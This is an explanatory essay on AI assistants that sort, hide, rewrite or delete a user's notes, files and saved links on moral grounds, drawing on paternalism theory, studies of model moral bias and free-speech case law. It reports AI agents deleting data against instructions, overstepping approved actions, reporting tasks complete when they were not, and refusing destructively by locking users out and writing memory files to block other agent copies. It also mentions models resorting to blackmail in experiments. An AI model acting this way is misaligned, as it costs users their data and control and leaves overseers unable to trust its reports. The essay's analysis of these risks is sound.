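# AI assistants that sort, label, rewrite or remove a user's own content on moral grounds

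## What an assistant can change in a person's information

An AI assistant is software that carries out tasks a person requests in ordinary language. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) defines an advanced assistant as an artificial agent that plans and executes sequences of actions on a user's behalf, in line with that user's expectations. Earlier products such as Siri and Alexa mostly set timers and answered questions. Current assistants sort mail, rename files, draft replies and summarise the news. These tasks require access to the material, which means an assistant can change what its user keeps and sees.

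A *user's own content* is whatever the person has written, saved, bought or received and keeps, such as notes, drafts, mail and bookmarks. The *information environment* also includes the feeds, search results and summaries through which the person sees other people's material. In *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants*, the philosopher Danaher treats tools such as notebooks and agendas as part of how people think, and points out that changing one part of this environment affects the rest.

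A *moral intervention* is a change an assistant makes to the information environment because it judges something there to be wrong. Here, "judges" means that the system classes an item as morally objectionable and makes the change for that reason. The word implies nothing about the software's inner life.

### How an assistant gets access

To give an assistant access to mail and calendars, the user signs in to the provider and approves a request. The provider then issues a token that lets the assistant read messages and often move, send or delete them. An assistant that runs on the user's own computer commonly has the permissions of the user's account, so it can open folders and run commands. An assistant can also reach bookmarks stored in a browser's files or in an online collection. Many assistants keep notes about the user, called a memory, which they read in later sessions. With feeds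 and search results, the assistant usually leaves the source unchanged, but the user may read its selection or summary instead of the original.

OpenClaw, an open-source agent released in November 2025, shows how wide an assistant's access can be. It runs on the user's machine, and Krebs on Security (2026) describes such agents as able to reach files and online services and automate almost any task. The product's website offers to clear the user's inbox, send emails and manage the calendar, according to *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026). This access is far broader than any one request requires, because the permission that lets an assistant archive a newsletter will often also let it delete ten years of letters.

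### Two thousand saved links

Suppose a user asks an assistant to tidy their 2,000 saved links. Most lead to recipes, news stories and software manuals. The rest include extremist sites, sources of pirated books, a hunting forum and some gambling pages.

An assistant cannot tell from the list why the user saved the pages. A researcher who studies radicalisation needs the extremist sites. A religious believer who regards gambling as a sin may welcome the removal of the gambling pages, or may have saved them to prepare a talk against it. A betting site is a danger to a recovering gambler, but the site's page for blocking one's own account is helpful. The user may also simply like hunting and the occasional bet.

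Much of what an assistant does to a user's list of saved pages will have no moral ground. Correcting a saved title that no longer matches its page serves accuracy, isolating a page that tries to install malware serves security, and merging duplicates serves relevance. If a court orders the company hosting the list to disable a link, the company acts from legal duty. The ground is moral when the assistant buries or deletes a gambling page because gambling is wrong, even though the page works, is safe and lawful, and plainly interests the user.

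Several of these grounds often apply at once. A pirated-book site can carry malware, expose the host to a copyright claim and also count, on many moral views, as theft from authors. A rough test is to imagine that the other grounds are absent. If the assistant would still act when the site was safe and nobody had a legal claim against the host, the intervention is at least partly moral.

### Where the moral judgment comes from

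Training makes an assistant's underlying language model ready to object to some requests, which is different from objecting to the material that comes with them. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) examines this difference using 1,357 harmful entries in ten categories, which stand in for material a user supplies for an innocent task such as translation. Models may process such material faithfully because nothing in the task itself looks objectionable, and the risk is greater in tasks that rely heavily on what the user supplies. The paper treats this as a defect because a professional human translator would refuse. Tidying bookmarks is an innocent task that consists almost entirely of user-supplied material, so a developer who trained the defect away might also produce an assistant more inclined to judge its user's folders.

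Developers also write content rules for their models, and *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) lists some of these and matches them to values. For instance, it matches respect for creators' rights with justice and truthfulness. Another rule forbids contributing to extremist agendas that promote violence. Both rules are clearly relevant to the saved links, but they govern what a model may generate, and applying them to what a user may keep is a further step. The ban on sexual content involving minors already covers some of the user's material, because it extends to transforming content that the user provides.

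Developers apply some of their policy through filters around the model, which they can change without notice. The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026) collects complaints about an August 2026 update to Google's Gemini app. Users reported that the updated app blocked harmless fiction and even a question about converting a document to Markdown, a simple text format. The update's release notes did not mention filters. The site exists to criticise AI and relies on users' own accounts, so it cannot establish how often this happened, but the complaints illustrate how a developer could apply a new standard without users knowing.

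A business that builds a product on another company's model can give the model its own instructions through the system prompt, a block of text that the model receives before the user's first message. *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026), which ran an experiment on agents that overstep, used the system prompt to give agents an ethical outlook in two or three sentences. One version told the agent to maximise overall welfare, even if that meant bending rules, and another told it to follow established rules whatever the outcome. A company selling a family-friendly reading app could just as easily write in the system prompt that gambling is wrong, and its customers might never see that sentence.

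The remaining source of moral standards is the user's own settings. *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?* (2025) tested DIY-MOD, a tool that lets people create specific filters for their feeds by telling a conversational AI what they would rather not see. Participants used it for phobias and reminders of trauma. Several called it a form of self-care, though some worried about building themselves an echo chamber. Most of these filters reflect personal sensitivity more than moral conviction, but a religious user could set up a filter against gambling in the same way.

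The four sources can disagree about a single link. Gabriel and colleagues hold that an assistant must respond to the competing claims of users, developers and society, but this doesn't settle whose view prevails in a private folder. *Positive Alignment* (2026) raises a similar question about AI systems designed to promote human flourishing, which is whether individuals, communities, companies or democratic institutions have the standing to define it. The question is most pressing when the assistant acts for the user's own good without consent, which philosophers call paternalism.

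### Five operations and three features

Whatever its source, a moral judgment can lead an assistant to do five different things.

| Operation | What the assistant does | With the gambling pages |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | Changes the order or prominence of items, or selects which ones to show | Puts them at the bottom of the last folder |
| Labelling | Attaches a mark, warning or comment to an item that stays available | Tags them "harmful" |
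| Rewriting | Changes the wording of an item, or leaves things out of a new version or summary | Replaces the user's title "Good odds" with "Betting site (avoid)" |
| Removing | Deletes an item, hides it or blocks the way to it | Deletes the links |
| Declining | Openly leaves all or part of the task undone, and the content as it was | Sorts everything else and tells the user that it left these alone |

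These categories overlap somewhat. Sorting an item to position 1,990 of 2,000 doesn't remove it, but a user who never scrolls that far has effectively lost it. Declining a request is different because it leaves the user's content unchanged.

How serious any of these is depends heavily on whether the user authorised the change, can see it and can undo it.

A user authorises a change by asking for it or by agreeing in advance to changes of that kind. A request to "tidy" plausibly covers duplicates and dead links, but only a strained reading would make it cover a moral judgment about hunting. In the system card for GPT-5.6, the safety report that accompanies the model, OpenAI found a greater tendency than in GPT-5.5 to go beyond the user's intent. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes a case from that report in which a user approved the removal of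 three named virtual machines. The agent could not find them and deleted work on three others without asking. OpenAI also warned in the system card that the model could treat any action as permitted unless someone had explicitly forbidden it. An assistant that did this would also treat a request that never mentioned morals as permission to tidy on moral grounds.

A change is silent when nobody tells the user about it and the user would not easily notice it. A user would probably not notice 30 links missing from 2,000, for example. The assistant's own report is an imperfect safeguard. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira and colleagues, describes a study in which twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents that had email accounts, file systems and persistent memory. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that in several cases these agents reported a task as complete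 when the state of the system showed otherwise. A log that the mail or file service keeps independently is better evidence of what changed.

A user can undo a change only if there is a copy of the original, preferably one the assistant cannot touch. In November 2026, the law professor William Baude asked Anthropic's assistant Claude to renumber some pages, and it deleted a syllabus and a year of lecture notes. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, reports that the files survived only because Dropbox held earlier versions that Claude could not access. The user also has to notice a deletion in time, because many services empty their trash after some weeks.

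### What has been observed

As of early December 2026, there is no publicly documented case of an assistant removing a user's own content or saved links on moral grounds. Assistants have deleted a lot of users' material, but the well-known cases were errors.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit, an AI service that writes software, and had told its agent in writing to make no more changes without explicit permission. The agent still ran a database command that deleted the project's data. Hackaday reproduces a message the agent later generated, which states that it had violated the instruction. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company was starting to separate test databases from live ones.

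The OpenClaw incident of February 2026 is closer to everyday use. Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, asked the OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved. It had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox. On her main inbox it deleted more than 200 messages, according to TechBriefly (2026), and she had to run to the computer that hosted it because she could not stop it from her phone. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records Yue's explanation that the agent lost her instruction during context compaction, in which the software condenses earlier messages in a long session because a model can take in only so much text at once.

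Assistants have deleted files by accident in other cases too. That same month, the investor Nick Davidov asked Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent, to organise his wife's desktop and delete temporary Office files, a request much like "tidy my links". It deleted a folder with about 15 years of family photos, which Davidov later recovered with help from Apple. The AI Incident Database classes the deletion as unintentional (*Incident 1441*). GPT-5.6 also deleted users' files in July 2026. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI said the most common cause was that the model tried to set up a temporary directory and deleted the user's home directory by mistake (quoted in Willison, 2026).

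In these accounts, no deletion depended on what the files contained. A moral removal would be selective, for example deleting pages about gambling but keeping recipes, so investigators should look for that selectivity. It would also be much harder to spot than an empty inbox. Incident databases contain what people notice and report, so the lack of a documented case is weak evidence that none has occurred. Asking models what they would do does not settle the question either. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes experiments by Lynch and colleagues in which models that score well on ordinary tests of safety and judgment still resorted, in some cases, to blackmail or leaks when given autonomy and conflicting goals.

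The closest reports are of agents obstructing their users. *AIs Should Never Refuse Destructively* (hadad, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, uses the term "destructive refusals" for cases where an agent does more than say no. In one, an agent locked someone out of their own company's AI system for more than 24 hours. In others, agents wrote memory files to stop other copies of themselves from completing a task. The post does not say what the agents objected to, so a moral motive is possible but unproven. AI Safety Newsletter's *Moltbook Exposes Risky AI Behavior* describes an agent on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, that had the goal "save the environment". It began to spam other agents with ecological advice and allegedly locked its owner out of every account when the owner tried to intervene. A reader of the newsletter asked whether there was convincing evidence that this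 had happened or whether it was a prank, and the story is too poorly supported to rely on much.

For saved links, the closest precedent involves no assistant. *Google Removes 'Pirate' URLs from Users' Privately Saved Links* (Van der Sar, 2023), published on the news site TorrentFreak, reports that in August 2023 Google began applying copyright takedowns from its search engine to links that users had saved privately. Winaero's *Google now removes users' saved URLs due to DMCA* adds that the removals affected the "Saved" collections in Google accounts but not synced browser bookmarks. Google acted under its copyright policy, and users had not asked for the change. It emailed them when it removed a link, so they could see what had changed.

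## Paternalism, moral improvement and moral enforcement

Philosophers classify interference by the reason behind it, and much of the dispute over moral interventions is about which reasons are good enough. When Google removed links from its users' saved collections in 2023, it acted for copyright holders. If it had removed the same links because it thought that reading pirated books makes people dishonest, the removal would have been paternalistic and Google would have needed a different justification.

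### Dworkin's three conditions

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin defines paternalism by three conditions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*. X acts paternalistically towards Y when:

1. what X does, or fails to do, interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy;
2. X acts without Y's consent;
3. X acts only because X believes this will improve Y's welfare, or otherwise promote Y's interests, values or good.

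Suppose an assistant hides the gambling pages among a user's 2,000 saved links so that the user will bet less. The user asked for tidying and never agreed to this, which meets Dworkin's second condition even if the user is unaware of it. The assistant's reason is the user's welfare. Whether hiding a link interferes with the user's liberty is less clear, because the user can still type the betting site's address into a browser. But Dworkin counts lying, and withholding information that a person has a right to, as clear cases of interference, and silently hiding someone's own links looks a lot like withholding. *Internal and External Paternalism* uses a wider definition that includes interference with a person's decision-making, so the assistant's action would count even if the user could find the site again in a minute.

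The word "only" in the third condition also matters. A developer that hides gambling pages because a regulator might complain does not meet the condition, since it is acting to protect itself rather than for its users' good. Mixed motives are harder to classify, and Dworkin leaves open whether "only" is too strict.

### Kinds of paternalism

*Soft paternalism*, which Joel Feinberg defended in *Harm to Self* (1986), permits interference with self-harming conduct only when the conduct is substantially involuntary, or when a brief interference is needed to find out whether it is voluntary. In John Stuart Mill's standard example, someone is about to cross a damaged bridge and nobody can warn them, perhaps because they speak another language. A soft paternalist would hold them back, but would let them cross once they understood the danger. A *hard* paternalist would sometimes stop even a person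 who understood the danger and still wanted to cross. Mill's example assumes that a warning is impossible, but an assistant can nearly always ask its user, so soft paternalism would seldom justify more than leaving the links alone until the user answers.

A *weak* paternalist corrects only mistakes about how to reach goals the person already has, while a *strong* paternalist also overrides goals that seem mistaken. For example, hiding betting sites from someone who is trying to quit is weak paternalism, but hiding them from someone who enjoys betting and doesn't want to stop is strong paternalism.

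*Moral paternalism* aims to make a person morally better. Dworkin distinguishes it from the more familiar paternalism concerned with health, money and happiness. Some moral paternalists believe that improving a person's character makes their life go better, while others would improve it even if it didn't.

*Epistemic paternalism*, as Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij describes it in *Epistemic Paternalism: A Defence* (2013), is interfering with someone's inquiry, without consulting them, to improve what they know or believe. Alvin Goldman introduced the idea in a 1991 article with an example from the courts, where judges keep some evidence from jurors, such as a defendant's past crimes, because jurors would probably give it too much weight. The example gives limited support for filtering a private folder, because jurors decide another person's fate under public rules and someone reading at home does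 neither.

### Moral enforcement

Moral enforcement is acting to uphold a moral rule for its own sake, whether or not anyone benefits. The best-known debate about it began in Britain in 1957, when the Wolfenden committee recommended decriminalizing private homosexual acts between consenting men. The judge Patrick Devlin objected in a 1959 lecture, later included in *The Enforcement of Morals* (1965). He argued that a shared morality holds a society together, so a society may use the law to protect its morality, much as it uses the law against treason.

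H.L.A. Hart replied in *Law, Liberty and Morality* (1963) that Devlin had no evidence that societies collapse when they tolerate private departures from sexual morality. He also thought Devlin had confused a change in a society's morality with the destruction of the society. Hart did accept some paternalism. English law does not accept the victim's consent as a defence to serious assault, and Hart explained this as protecting people from themselves rather than as enforcing morality.

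Devlin's argument applies poorly to AI assistants. He defended a society's right to use its laws to protect the morality that its ordinary members shared. A software company is not a society, and its assistant may enforce a rule that ordinary members of the user's society do not accept.

The table shows how the same act, hiding links, falls under different headings depending on the reason for it.

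| Ground | Gambling pages | Extremist sites | Pirated books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft paternalism | The user opens them compulsively | The user thinks a recruiting site is a history forum | The user thinks the copies are legal |
| Hard paternalism | The user knows the odds and keeps losing money | The user knowingly risks being drawn into a violent group | The user knowingly risks a lawsuit |
| Moral paternalism | Betting makes the user greedy | Hatred corrupts the user's character | Copying makes the user dishonest |
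| Epistemic paternalism | Tipsters mislead the user about the odds | Propaganda gives the user false beliefs | Garbled copies misinform the user |
| Moral enforcement | Gambling is wrong | Keeping such material is wrong | Copying without paying is theft |

The table leaves out grounds that concern harm to other people, such as protecting the possible victims of extremists or the income of authors.

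### The case for intervening

The argument for letting an assistant intervene has five premises:

1. People often fail by their own standards.
2. Some of the material they keep contributes to these failures or harms them in other ways.
3. An assistant can foresee which material will do so.
4. A small change, such as moving a link to the bottom of a folder, would prevent some of the harm and cost the person little.
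5. Anyone who can cheaply prevent people from harming themselves has good reason to do it, even without asking.

If all five are true, an assistant has good reason to make the change. The last premise is the main moral claim. Arneson (1998) states the idea behind it in *Paternalism*: if one can prevent people from harming themselves, there is no reason not to.

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein defend a modest form of paternalism, based on research showing that people often choose badly. They define a *nudge* as a change in how options are presented that doesn't remove any of them or change their cost much. For example, employers raise savings rates when they enrol staff in a pension by default and let them opt out. Thaler and Sunstein would nudge people only towards goals those people already have, so making a contented gambler's gambling pages harder to find would not qualify.

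Sarah Conly goes much further in *Against Autonomy* (2012). She objects that nudges leave the bad option available, so the people who most need help may still take it. She also finds nudges manipulative, because they exploit faulty thinking, whereas a ban is at least open. She therefore defends outright bans, on cigarettes for example, if the conduct defeats the person's own long-term goals and the ban works, is the most efficient way of preventing the conduct, and has benefits that outweigh its drawbacks. Conly is writing about public laws, and she rejects the idea that the state should choose people's ends for them. Her argument would not support an assistant that silently hid gambling pages on the grounds that gambling is wrong. An assistant that hid them to save a compulsive gambler's money would still lack the openness that she counts in favour of bans.

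A defender of moral improvement has to draw on someone else, such as Robert George. In *Making Men Moral* (1993), George concedes that no law can make people virtuous, because virtue requires choosing well for the right reasons. But he argues that laws can remove occasions for vice, keep people from settling into corrupting habits and teach them what is right. An assistant that hides the gambling pages without the user's knowledge might remove an occasion for vice, but it can't teach the user anything by doing so.

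The argument assumes that people fail by their own standards. It therefore plausibly covers the recovering gambler, but it does not cover the user who sees nothing wrong with betting and can afford it. To cover that user, a moral paternalist would have to claim that people often fail by the *correct* moral standard, and would need some reason to think that the assistant knows that standard.

### Fallibility and individuality

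In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argued that each person knows their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can, so when society interferes in purely personal conduct, it will probably interfere wrongly. He also held that people who suppress an opinion assume they cannot be mistaken about it.

A defender of intervention can reply that an assistant is much better informed than any Victorian legislator. With access to years of mail and bank statements, it might detect a pattern of losses that the user has not admitted to anyone. This is a fair reply on factual questions, such as whether someone who opens betting sites late at night tends to lose money. But the data often leave out why a person did something, and bank statements cannot show that gambling is wrong. Mill's objection is therefore somewhat weaker against a well-informed assistant that protects a user's finances,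 but it still applies almost fully to one that tries to improve the user's morals.

Mill's point about error also has a limit. In *Paternalism* (1972), Dworkin separates two arguments in Mill, one from good consequences and one from the absolute value of free choice. The argument from consequences can create only a presumption against interference. If someone could identify the cases in which interference does more good than harm, the argument would permit it in those cases.

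The appeal to free choice bears more on what counts as harm. For Mill, a person's way of arranging their life is best "because it is his own mode", whatever its other merits. If that is right, an assistant could improve a user's bank balance and still leave the user worse off. The usual reply is that a restriction now can protect freedom later. Mill himself gave this reason for not enforcing contracts in which people sell themselves into slavery. Compulsive gambling may be a milder case, since it uses up money that later choices depend on. Conly would add that people overrate the value of choosing for themselves. Both replies are hard to apply to a hunting forum.

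### The cost of a small change

Koralus (2025) argues in *The philosophic turn for AI agents* that nudging by AI agents threatens to become a soft form of totalitarianism, even if each nudge is small. Putting fruit at eye level in a canteen affects only what people choose for lunch, whereas an AI agent could steer choices in almost every part of a person's life.

The argument rests on what Koralus calls decentralised adaptive learning. Markets and science correct themselves, mostly without central control, because many people try different things and respond to the results. An assistant that filters people's options through a fixed model of what is good for them gives them fewer chances to discover that the model is wrong. Koralus adds that people discover their values partly by making decisions. If an assistant moves a user's hunting forum to the bottom of a folder, the user has one less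 occasion to work out what they think about hunting. Over time, the assistant may shape the standards by which the user would judge it.

Sunstein's usual answer to such worries is that influence is unavoidable, because a list has to have some order. Koralus replies that people make many choices the same way however the options are framed, and that an arrangement nobody designed differs from one built to steer people, just as the streets of an old town differ from those of a planned city. Sorting a user's saved links by date makes some more prominent than others, but not on the basis of a moral view about, for example, gambling.

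Sunstein also suggests that AI could tailor nudges to the individual, which could address a real problem. Research that Koralus cites found that warning labels on sugary drinks had little effect on people with poor self-control and a stronger effect on people who had no self-control problem and disliked the labels. But tailoring makes nudges harder to challenge, because if one person sees warnings and another does not, they have no shared experience to complain about. Koralus also asks who would buy an agent that confronts them with warnings they dislike. A recovering gambler might, but would have consented to the warnings.

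Koralus prefers an assistant that acts like a good philosophy tutor, raising the important questions and leaving the student to answer them. The aim is a judgment that would survive an appropriate range of further questions. But such a tutor would also be highly personalised, and whoever selects the questions has influence over the user. Koralus accepts that questions can manipulate, and requires the system to seek the truth itself and to draw its questions from communities the user has chosen to join. That is a lot to ask of a commercial product. Still, users can refuse to answer a question, which gives them a choice they don't have when an assistant makes changes they never notice.

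### The insult in substituting one's judgment

Some critics would object even if the assistant were right about the harm and the change had no drawbacks. They deny that preventing users from harming themselves, even with little burden, is a good enough reason to act without asking.

Seana Shiffrin argues in a 2000 article that paternalism is wrong because one person substitutes their judgment for another's, on a matter that is properly the other's to control, believing their own judgment to be better. On this account, the motive need not be the other person's welfare. An assistant that hid the pirated books for their authors' sake could still be paternalistic if what a person keeps in a private folder is theirs to decide. Jonathan Quong's account in *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011) requires both a motive of benefiting the person and a negative judgment about their ability to manage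 the matter well. Quong argues that treating competent adults this way conflicts with their standing as free and equal citizens who can form and pursue their own idea of a good life.

Conly answers that paternalism is not insulting, because everyone, including lawmakers, reasons badly in predictable ways. This is persuasive for a seat-belt law, which also binds the legislators who passed it. It is less persuasive when a company restricts what customers can find in their own folders but does not have to follow the same restrictions.

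The developer who wrote the rule thought that some adults could not be trusted with their own links, so a user who finds links missing will reasonably take offence at the developer, even if the software has no low opinion of anybody. If the tendency emerged in training without anyone choosing it, neither Shiffrin's nor Quong's account of paternalism fits well, but the user has still lost control of the folder.

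Philosophers also disagree about how much the insult matters. Kantians often treat the duty to respect another person's rational agency as absolute. Quong regards paternalism as only presumptively wrong, so a large enough benefit could outweigh the insult. Moving a few bookmarks rarely brings a large benefit, and the assistant could usually achieve the same benefit by asking the user first.

### The argument from scale

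A human secretary with odd views about gambling can spoil one employer's files, while a widely used model that makes the same mistake can repeat it in millions of folders. This difference in scale is harder to weigh than it seems, though critics often treat it as a decisive reason against moral interventions by AI.

Suppose a million people have assistants, each with a 5% chance of making a wrong moral judgment about a certain kind of page. If the assistants err independently, about 50,000 people suffer a wrong change, give or take a few hundred. If all the assistants run on one model that makes a single judgment for everyone, there is a 5% chance that a million people suffer a wrong change and a 95% chance that nobody does. The average is 50,000 in both cases, so sharing a model does not by itself increase the expected number of errors. A shared model also has a clear advantage, because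 its developer can find a fault once and correct it for everyone.

Uniform error does cause other problems. When every folder gets the same treatment, a mistake can last longer because users have no differently treated folder to compare with their own. The errors also repeatedly affect the people whose values differ most from the model's. Koralus points out that centrally set criteria give people a reason to exploit them, as companies already try to optimise their pages for ChatGPT's answers. A betting company that learnt how one popular model recognises gambling sites could disguise its own site so that the model missed it for every user.

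In practice the uniformity is only partial. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) asked ten models survey questions about values and opinions, repeating each question 20 times. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same answer every time to 77% of the questions it answered, and DeepSeek V4 to only 15%. But switching to another company's model may not bring much variety in moral reasoning. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) compared the reasons people and models gave for their ethical verdicts, and found that leading models were more similar to one another than the human annotators were to each other. People and models often chose different principles even when they reached the same verdict.

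The argument also assumes that models make moral errors, which is hard to show without first settling what is right. Inconsistency, however, is an error on any moral view. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that models tended to answer "no" more often than "yes" to moral dilemmas, even when the situations were logically identical. Disagreement with the public is weaker evidence of error, since majorities have been badly wrong about morality before, but it does show that a model's moral interventions would impose standards that differ from the public's.

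### Whose moral judgments models reflect

In the most recent measurement, Wightman and colleagues compared the ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel who had answered the European Social Survey in 2023 and 2024. For each question, they divided the gap between a person's answer and the model's usual answer by the number of possible answers, then subtracted the result from 1, so a score of 1 means complete agreement.

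Average scores ranged from 0.581 to 0.745, depending on the model. On a question with ten possible answers, these would correspond to typical gaps of about four steps and two and a half steps from the average respondent. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, perhaps partly because it tended to choose the middle of the scale. The models were some distance from the average respondent in every country. Agreement was best in Sweden and worst in Bulgaria, but the difference was a modest 0.09, or a little under one step on a ten-answer question.

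Group differences were similar across models. Richer, more educated and less religious people agreed with the models more. Muslims had the lowest scores of any social or religious group, 0.035 below average. The survey covers political and social opinions as well as moral ones. The comparison left out eight questions that at least one model would not answer, many of them on controversial subjects. The comparison may therefore understate disagreement on the topics most likely to prompt a moral intervention.

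Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, asked an older model, GPT-4o-mini, how far 13 kinds of conduct can be justified, using the languages of the countries they studied, and compared its moral judgments with national surveys. Even when asked in the local language, the model agreed best with the publics of English-speaking and Western European countries. It judged cheating on taxes, dodging fares and similar offences more harshly than people almost everywhere did. The study did not cover pirated books, but the model might well judge those harshly too. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a similar tendency in two older ChatGPT models, which rated bad actions as worse than 940 human participants did.

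*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) compared models' verdicts with people's on 1,618 everyday dilemmas from an online advice forum. Where nearly all commenters agreed, the models' verdicts matched theirs closely. Where commenters were evenly split, the share of "acceptable" verdicts from GPT models differed from the commenters' share by about 34 percentage points on average, because the models usually settled on one answer. Ten values accounted for 81.6% of those the models cited, compared with 35.2% for people. The models cited autonomy most often, at 22.3% of mentions compared with 5.5% among people. This might make them reluctant to act paternalistically, but the values a model cites in a discussion may not predict what it does to a user's files. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that larger and more recent models, such as GPT-5.1,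 gave more decisive verdicts in moral scenarios than early models did, and that most models leaned heavily towards following rules.

A developer might try to solve the problem by having the assistant apply the norms of the user's own country, but the model would first have to know those norms. *EvalMORAAL* (Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri, 2025) tested how well 20 models predicted moral attitudes in dozens of countries. The correlation with survey results averaged 0.82 for Western regions and 0.61 elsewhere, although the best models reached about 0.90 overall on the larger of two surveys. *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) reports a comparison with 90,802 people in 48 countries, in which models overestimated the moral concerns of Western populations and underestimated those of people in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. Both studies used models that are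 now old, and newer ones may predict better.

Even if models predicted national norms better, those norms would not be a good guide to handling one person's folder. In the European data, country alone explained between 7% and 28% of the variation in how well individuals agreed with a given model, so most of the variation was between people in the same country. A Swedish Muslim and a Swedish atheist, for example, may want the same gambling pages handled very differently.

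The disagreement might shrink with use, because people's moral views can move towards the model's. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) reports an experiment in which some participants used a model programmed to reason from moral rules and others used one programmed to weigh consequences. In the first group, the average score for rule-based thinking rose from −0.23 to 0.60, then fell to 0.37 at a third measurement. In the second, the average score for consequence-based thinking rose from −0.24 to 0.60, then fell to 0.44. If assistants have a similar effect outside the laboratory, a fall in complaints about moral interventions would not prove that the interventions had been right, because users might just have come to share the model's moral views.

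## Why a person's own notes, files and links have special protection

The objections to paternalism apply to interference with a person's notes just as they apply to interference with their diet. Notes, files and saved links may deserve extra protection because people read them, control them and use them to remember things, though these reasons apply better to some items than to others.

### The freedom to read

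T. M. Scanlon's *A theory of freedom of expression* (1972) begins its defence of free speech with the audience, whereas most defences begin with the speaker. Scanlon asked what authority a government could have over citizens who see themselves as equal, autonomous and rational. Such citizens insist on deciding for themselves what to believe and how to weigh reasons for action. They could not accept a government that kept ideas from them on the grounds that they might find them convincing.

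Under what Scanlon called the Millian Principle, two kinds of harm can never help justify a legal restriction on expression: the harm of coming to hold false beliefs, and harm that people do merely because someone persuaded them it was worth doing. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the principle limits the reasons a government may give for a restriction rather than listing protected acts. A government may still punish someone who orders a robbery or supplies the means for it. Among the saved links, an essay in praise of gambling only persuades people to gamble, while a site that takes bets also supplies the means.

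The principle is probably too strong, because it would rule out a ban on deceptive advertising, which does its harm by creating false beliefs. In *Comment on Baker's autonomy and free speech*, Scanlon says he now thinks the theory is mistaken in important respects, and he came to prefer weighing people's interests as speakers and audiences. Godfrey-Smith (2026) still uses the 1972 paper, including ideas Scanlon has disowned, to argue for broad tolerance of expression. For a private folder, the choice between Scanlon's two views matters less than it might seem. Even if interests must be weighed, a user has a strong interest in reading what they saved, and an assistant can usually serve the interest in protection by asking the user.

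In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a state cannot make mere private possession of obscene material a crime. Officers had a warrant to search a man's home for evidence of illegal bookmaking. They found three reels of film in a desk drawer, watched them on his projector, judged them obscene and arrested him. A jury convicted him of possessing obscene matter, and the Court reversed the conviction.

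Georgia argued that if it could protect a citizen's body, it could also protect his mind. Justice Thurgood Marshall suspected that this amounted to a right to control "the moral content of a person's thoughts". He answered the claim that obscene films might lead to crime by saying that a state could just as well ban chemistry books because readers might make homemade spirits. The ruling did not affect laws against possessing stolen goods and took no position on secret defence papers, and the Court later allowed states to ban possession of child sexual abuse images.

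Three justices would have reversed on another ground, which applies even better to AI assistants. The warrant allowed the officers to look for gambling records but not to seize films. Similarly, a user who asks an assistant to sort a folder has not asked it to check the contents for immorality.

In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a 1962 law because it forced people to ask in writing for their own mail. Under the law, customs officials examined unsealed mail from certain communist countries. If they classed an item as "communist political propaganda", the Post Office held it, sent the addressee a card, and destroyed the item unless the card was returned within 20 days. Corliss Lamont, a philosopher, sued over a copy of the *Peking Review*. The government's lawyers called marking the card a "trifling task", according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's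 *Listeners' Rights in the Time of Propaganda*. The Court expected the requirement to deter many people from asking for their mail, especially teachers and officials who feared for their jobs.

Five years later, in *Rowan v. Post Office Dept* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a law that also stopped mail. Anyone who received an advertisement they considered sexually provocative could have the Post Office order the sender to stop writing to them. Mail-order firms objected that the law violated their right to communicate. The Court answered that a mailer's right stops at the mailbox of a person who doesn't want the mail.

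*Lamont* and *Rowan* came out differently because of who judged the mail and what happened if the addressee did nothing. In *Lamont* an official judged it, and addressees lost it unless they responded. The householder was the judge in *Rowan*, and the mail kept coming until the householder objected. No official could review that objection, even if it was to a dry goods catalogue. Citing *Lamont*, the Court also refused to let officials decide whether later mailings were "similar" to the first.

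An assistant that quarantines gambling pages and deletes them after 20 days unless the user objects repeats the arrangement in *Lamont*, while one that hides only what the user has told it to hide follows *Rowan*.

The comparison with *Lamont* is imperfect because in that case people feared that the government would learn what they read. The Knight First Amendment Institute notes that some judges and scholars think the decision forbids only that kind of forced disclosure. Someone who presses "restore" in an app is unlikely to lose a security clearance over it, though the developer may have a record. But saved links have a stronger claim to protection than Lamont's magazine did, because he had not subscribed to it and did not know who had sent it. Even the 1962 law exempted mail that people had subscribed to or that the Post Office otherwise knew they wanted, and saving a link is a clear sign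 that a person wants it.

Officials can also be bad at sorting other people's reading. In the 1950s, under an earlier version of the programme, they held up the Soviet book *Chess for Beginners* and issues of the London *Economist*. The conservative commentator George Sokolsky, who opposed communism, wrote to the Post Office that its business was to deliver the mail and that he did not want it to save him from his reading habits.

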